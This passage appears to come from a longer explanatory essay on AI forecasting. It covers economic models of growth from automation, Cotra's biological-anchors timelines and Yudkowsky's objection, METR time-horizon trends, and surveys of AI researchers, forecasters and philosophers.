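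Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at everything software now does. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the economy would grow by only about 2 percent in total. They also calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at half of all the work people do, which accounts for a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. The same formula gives a rise of 87 percent at GATE's elasticity of about 0.6. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the elasticity, which nobody has measured well for AI.

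They also looked at American business since 1950. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. Growth came mainly from giving machines more tasks, because making them better at the old ones soon added little to growth.

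The paper's weak point is its measure of automation. ChatGPT listed the essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far machines had taken over each one at different dates, a step the paper calls "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at constant growth. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that if machines can eventually replace every weak link, weak links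 delay an explosion without preventing it.

If 5 percent of tasks stayed human forever, output could rise at most 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 3.6-fold at 0.3, not counting gains from people getting better at those tasks. As candidates, Jones and Tonetti suggest helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. They say people seem likely to keep doing such work for at least several decades, which is a reasonable guess about robots but much weaker than claiming that no machine could ever do it.

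*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes the wide gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. The two sides can accept the same formula and still disagree this much if they assume different elasticities and different dates for automating the last human tasks.

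### Energy, materials and experiments

Growth might also be limited by factors unrelated to what machines can do. Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model and give it a weight of 10 percent. Doubling both machines and workers then raises output by only 87 percent. Returns on investment fall until building more machines is no longer profitable and growth stops. Wages peak after about ten years, even in the business-as-usual scenario, which has an endless supply of human tasks.

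This result assumes that technology stays constant, so nobody learns to use less of a scarce mineral or to replace it. Korinek and Suh also consider a version without the fixed supply, in which machines do research as well. There, better technology raises wages along with everything else, and with enough automation growth can become explosive. How much scarce materials matter therefore depends partly on how good AI becomes at research.

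Energy is a more immediate concern. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons compute growth might slow before 2030, though it concludes that current trends can probably continue until then.

Research depends on physical work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* considers chip design, robotics and biomedicine, and concludes that the pace of experiments is the most likely limit on automated science in general. Companies can build more laboratories, but many experiments would still be slow. Human scientists face the same delays, so slow growth caused by experiments or energy would not show that AI lacked some human ability.

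### What the economic data can show so far

US productivity figures for 2026 show no sign of explosive growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, which makes GATE's 23 percent for 2027 look even less likely. But it isn't evidence for or against rapid growth later, because all these models allow a slow start. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the path that ends in explosive growth is indistinguishable for 75 years from the path on which growth fades.

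Workers' share of income has fallen. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Such a fall would be expected if machines were replacing people faster than they were making human labor scarce. But higher profits for reasons unrelated to AI could also cause it, and one year of data isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

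Business use of AI is even harder to interpret. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures that a quarter of American businesses use AI. That share includes both firms that draft emails with a chatbot and firms that have automated a whole department, whereas the models depend on how many tasks machines do without people. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that only 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as before. That could mean AI is not yet good enough for most work, or that companies are slow to reorganise around it.

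Tests of AI ability, such as the Remote Labor Index, also don't measure how much the work AI still fails at would hold back the economy.

The models differ mainly over the last tasks to be automated, which makes them hard to test with data from the first. An economy in which machines will eventually do 90 percent of tasks can look exactly like one in which they will do all of them, until automation reaches 90 percent. The elasticity should become clearer sooner. If it is low, spending will shift strongly towards work that only people can do as automated work gets cheaper, and pay for that work will rise until machines can do it too.

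## Forecasts and expert surveys

Economic models use forecasters' estimates of when AI will be able to do each task. A belief that machines differ in kind from people can make these dates earlier or later. A forecaster who suspects a permanent gap in ability has to allow some chance that AI will never be able to do a task. One who thinks only that machines work by a different method may expect them to need more computing power than a brain, which would make the date later, or much less, which would make it earlier.

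### Dating AI from the brain's computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when developers would build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method has three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with biology that she called biological anchors.
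2. Estimate how fast developers' computing power is growing, counting better algorithms as extra computing power.
3. Find the year in which the available computing power reaches the amount required.

One anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 30 years of life come to about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup>, so developers were close to this anchor by 2020. Cotra gave it little weight because artificial networks need far more examples than children do. Her largest anchor is the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history.

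Her main anchors lie in between. They assume a network that does about as much computation each second as a brain, and ask how much training it would need. Roughly,

training operations = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

Training a system that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on ten trillion examples takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations if each example lasts a second and nearly 10<sup>33</sup> if each lasts a day. Long examples matter if the system has to learn to plan, because a plan's success can't be judged until the plan is finished.

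Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Doubts about whether brains and machines are comparable affect Cotra's forecast through the weights she gives her anchors. Epoch AI explains that she spread 90 percent of the weight across the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them are far too low. A sceptic could accept all her assumptions about chips and algorithms but raise that 10 percent to 50. If the sceptic also assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century if the anchors are all far too low, and changed nothing else, the chance of transformative AI would fall to about 28 percent by 2052 and 44 percent by 2100.

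### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses barely helps us estimate how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing numbers of operations was no better, and seemed better only because we know less about how brains and future AI systems use operations.

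Yudkowsky's historical example was a 1988 forecast by Moravec, who estimated that the brain does 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the computing power AI needs depends on how much its designers know, which nobody has graphed.

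Yudkowsky also thought AI could need less computation than a brain. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast machine that works in sequence can imitate many slow ones working side by side, but the reverse is not always possible. He therefore saw the difference in method between AI and the brain as a reason to expect AI earlier than Cotra did.

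Cotra's report had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that by the time anyone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper way. On this reading, the calculation gives a rough latest date, even if the first successful system is nothing like a brain. Defenders answered the comparison with 20 watts by pointing out that AI systems had improved steadily as developers used more computation, and that nobody had found a similar pattern for electrical power that computation didn't already explain.

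Yudkowsky replied that the brute-force method might not work. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. This is a serious objection to a latest date, because the date holds only if some affordable amount of training would be enough. Landgrebe and Smith think no such amount exists, so they have no reason to accept the date.

So far, scaling has worked better than Yudkowsky expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that no new type of AI has displaced neural networks and that computing power has remained a good guide to progress. But Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, and that Cotra's central date was about 20 years too late.

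He mainly blames Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year. She relied largely on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Epoch AI later estimated that training efficiency for leading models had actually risen about threefold a year, and a more recent estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues is sixfold. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, Cotra's method put the annual growth in effective computing power at 3.6-fold, when it was actually 10.7-fold.

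Going from GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> operations to 10<sup>33</sup>, a ten-billion-fold increase, takes 18 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than ten at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 2038 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of her model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander's "20 years too late" compares Cotra's date of 2052 with newer forecasts, since transformative AI has not arrived. If progress stalled tomorrow, 2052 might turn out to be too early. We can already check the growth rate, and Cotra was clearly wrong about it. Her choice of anchors mattered less. Alexander reports that the result barely changes if all of them are dropped except a human brain that learns from tasks lasting hours to days.

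### Extending measured trends

Forecasters can also set aside comparisons with the brain and extrapolate from measurements of AI's abilities over time, and METR's time horizons are a popular choice. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours in February 2026. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take three and a half more doublings. Models will get there in early 2028 if horizons double every seven months, as METR first found, or in spring 2027 if they double every four.

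Cotra, who now works at METR and uses its measurements, published a set of forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. By 5 March she had written on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that those about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Planned Obsolescence gave low odds to more extreme events that year, with a 10 percent chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research and development and a 5 percent chance that it would outperform the top human experts.

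The AI Futures Project uses the same trend to estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its next update (AI Futures Project, 2026), the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

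A trend in time horizons involves no claims about brains, but the forecaster still has to decide how long a horizon is long enough. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months before it could seriously improve itself. That guess depends on what human researchers do all day and whether their work splits into shorter pieces, so this step still requires a comparison with people.

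Extrapolation also assumes that no hidden barrier lies ahead. A curve that keeps rising and one that later levels off can fit the same data until shortly before the second one bends. The trend also covers only the tasks that were measured. METR's tasks are mostly tidy, so horizons could keep doubling even if models never learned to handle the vague problems that Jaeger thinks are beyond them. A sceptic can therefore accept the trend and still reject the forecast. But a sceptic who expects the curve to bend should also say where, and people who have made such predictions about AI have often been wrong.

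### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues carried out the largest survey of AI researchers in 2023. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those they contacted. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116.

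The two dates are 69 years apart, but an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap. One possible cause is that the second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and picturing a real surgeon at work may make automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have felt, as Dreyfus thought, that a job involves know-how that no list of tasks captures, but the survey doesn't show how many did.

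The answers were also unstable over time. A year earlier, the answers to the same questions had been 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation.

These dates are a poor guide to how many researchers believe in a permanent barrier. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The type of curve they used always approaches 100 percent eventually, so it cannot represent the view that something will never happen. Someone who thought machines would never do every job could only give low probabilities for the years in the question, which would move the average date later. The year 2116 might reflect many people who expect slow progress, or a minority who expect it to stop.

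The next survey in the series, from December 2024, is the latest large survey of AI researchers with results available, and more than 1,000 took part. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, so the median forecast was about 28 years too late on a question much narrower than when machines will do everything.

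For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This result, which critics of AI often cite, concerns only current methods, so a researcher could agree with the 76 percent and still expect a new method to produce AGI within ten years.

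It is also hard to say what would prove the 76 percent wrong. Since early 2025, developers have used far more computing power and relied much more on reinforcement learning and on agents that work for hours. People would disagree about whether this counts as scaling up existing methods or using new ones.

### Who was wrong, and in which direction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, with subject experts among 169 people who made predictions in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, which covered AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Both greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts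 8.6 percent, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes it as a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his and others' forecasts with what had happened. The table shows some of the results.

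| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
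| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

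Todd attributes his errors partly to how he extrapolated trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed a rate halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also misread benchmark scores. On the steady trends he was following, doubling from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as doubling from 10 to 20 percent, so low scores can climb quickly.

Todd also erred in giving AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. That gap delayed AI much less than he expected, though many critics of AI describe it as a difference in kind. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this progress in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus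 called his forecast "pure fantasy".

A smaller tally, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), points the other way. It follows 11 prominent public predictions and had settled five by September. Only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four set dates that were too early, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be the boldest, so the results fit Todd's finding that company leaders were too optimistic. But they suggest that the leaders' errors were sometimes larger than he allows.

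Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, and most of it concerns test scores and revenue. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected little effect on output or employment by now. The record is a good reason to discount confident claims that some specific ability is decades away. It is much weaker evidence about whether any ability is permanently out of reach, because AI could improve faster than forecasters expect and still have a limit.

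### Philosophers and the Undark interviews

Philosophers have answered questions that bear more directly on whether AI differs in kind from human intelligence. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 philosophers. About 39 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 percent rejected or leaned against it. Only about 3 percent thought that any AI system of the time was conscious. Among those who answered a question about Searle's Chinese room, 67 percent thought or leaned towards thinking that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and 18 percent thought it does.

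The PhilPapers survey questions are about experience and understanding. A philosopher who agrees with Searle can still expect machines to do every job, since the Chinese room in his thought experiment answers as well as a native speaker. The results therefore don't show how many philosophers expect a permanent gap in ability between humans and machines.

In September 2026 the science magazine Undark published interviews by Sara Talpos with five experts about whether AI can ever match human intelligence. *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?* (Downes, 2026) reports that most of them consider machine and human intelligence "fundamentally different". Emily Bender, for example, who co-wrote the octopus argument, pointed to the way people attach meaning to words. Five people chosen by a journalist are not a representative sample, and even a larger survey with the same result would only show what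 experts believe. How strongly it supported the existence of a barrier to AI matching human intelligence would depend on whether the experts had good reasons for believing in one.

Downes, who writes about education and technology, thinks the experts interviewed say how human and machine intelligence differ, but not why. He suspects that they don't know, because nobody can yet explain how people attach meaning to words. He believes that the two intelligences are fundamentally the same, with limited differences that come from what each is made of. But if nobody knows how people attach meaning to words, he can't be sure that machines do it the same way.
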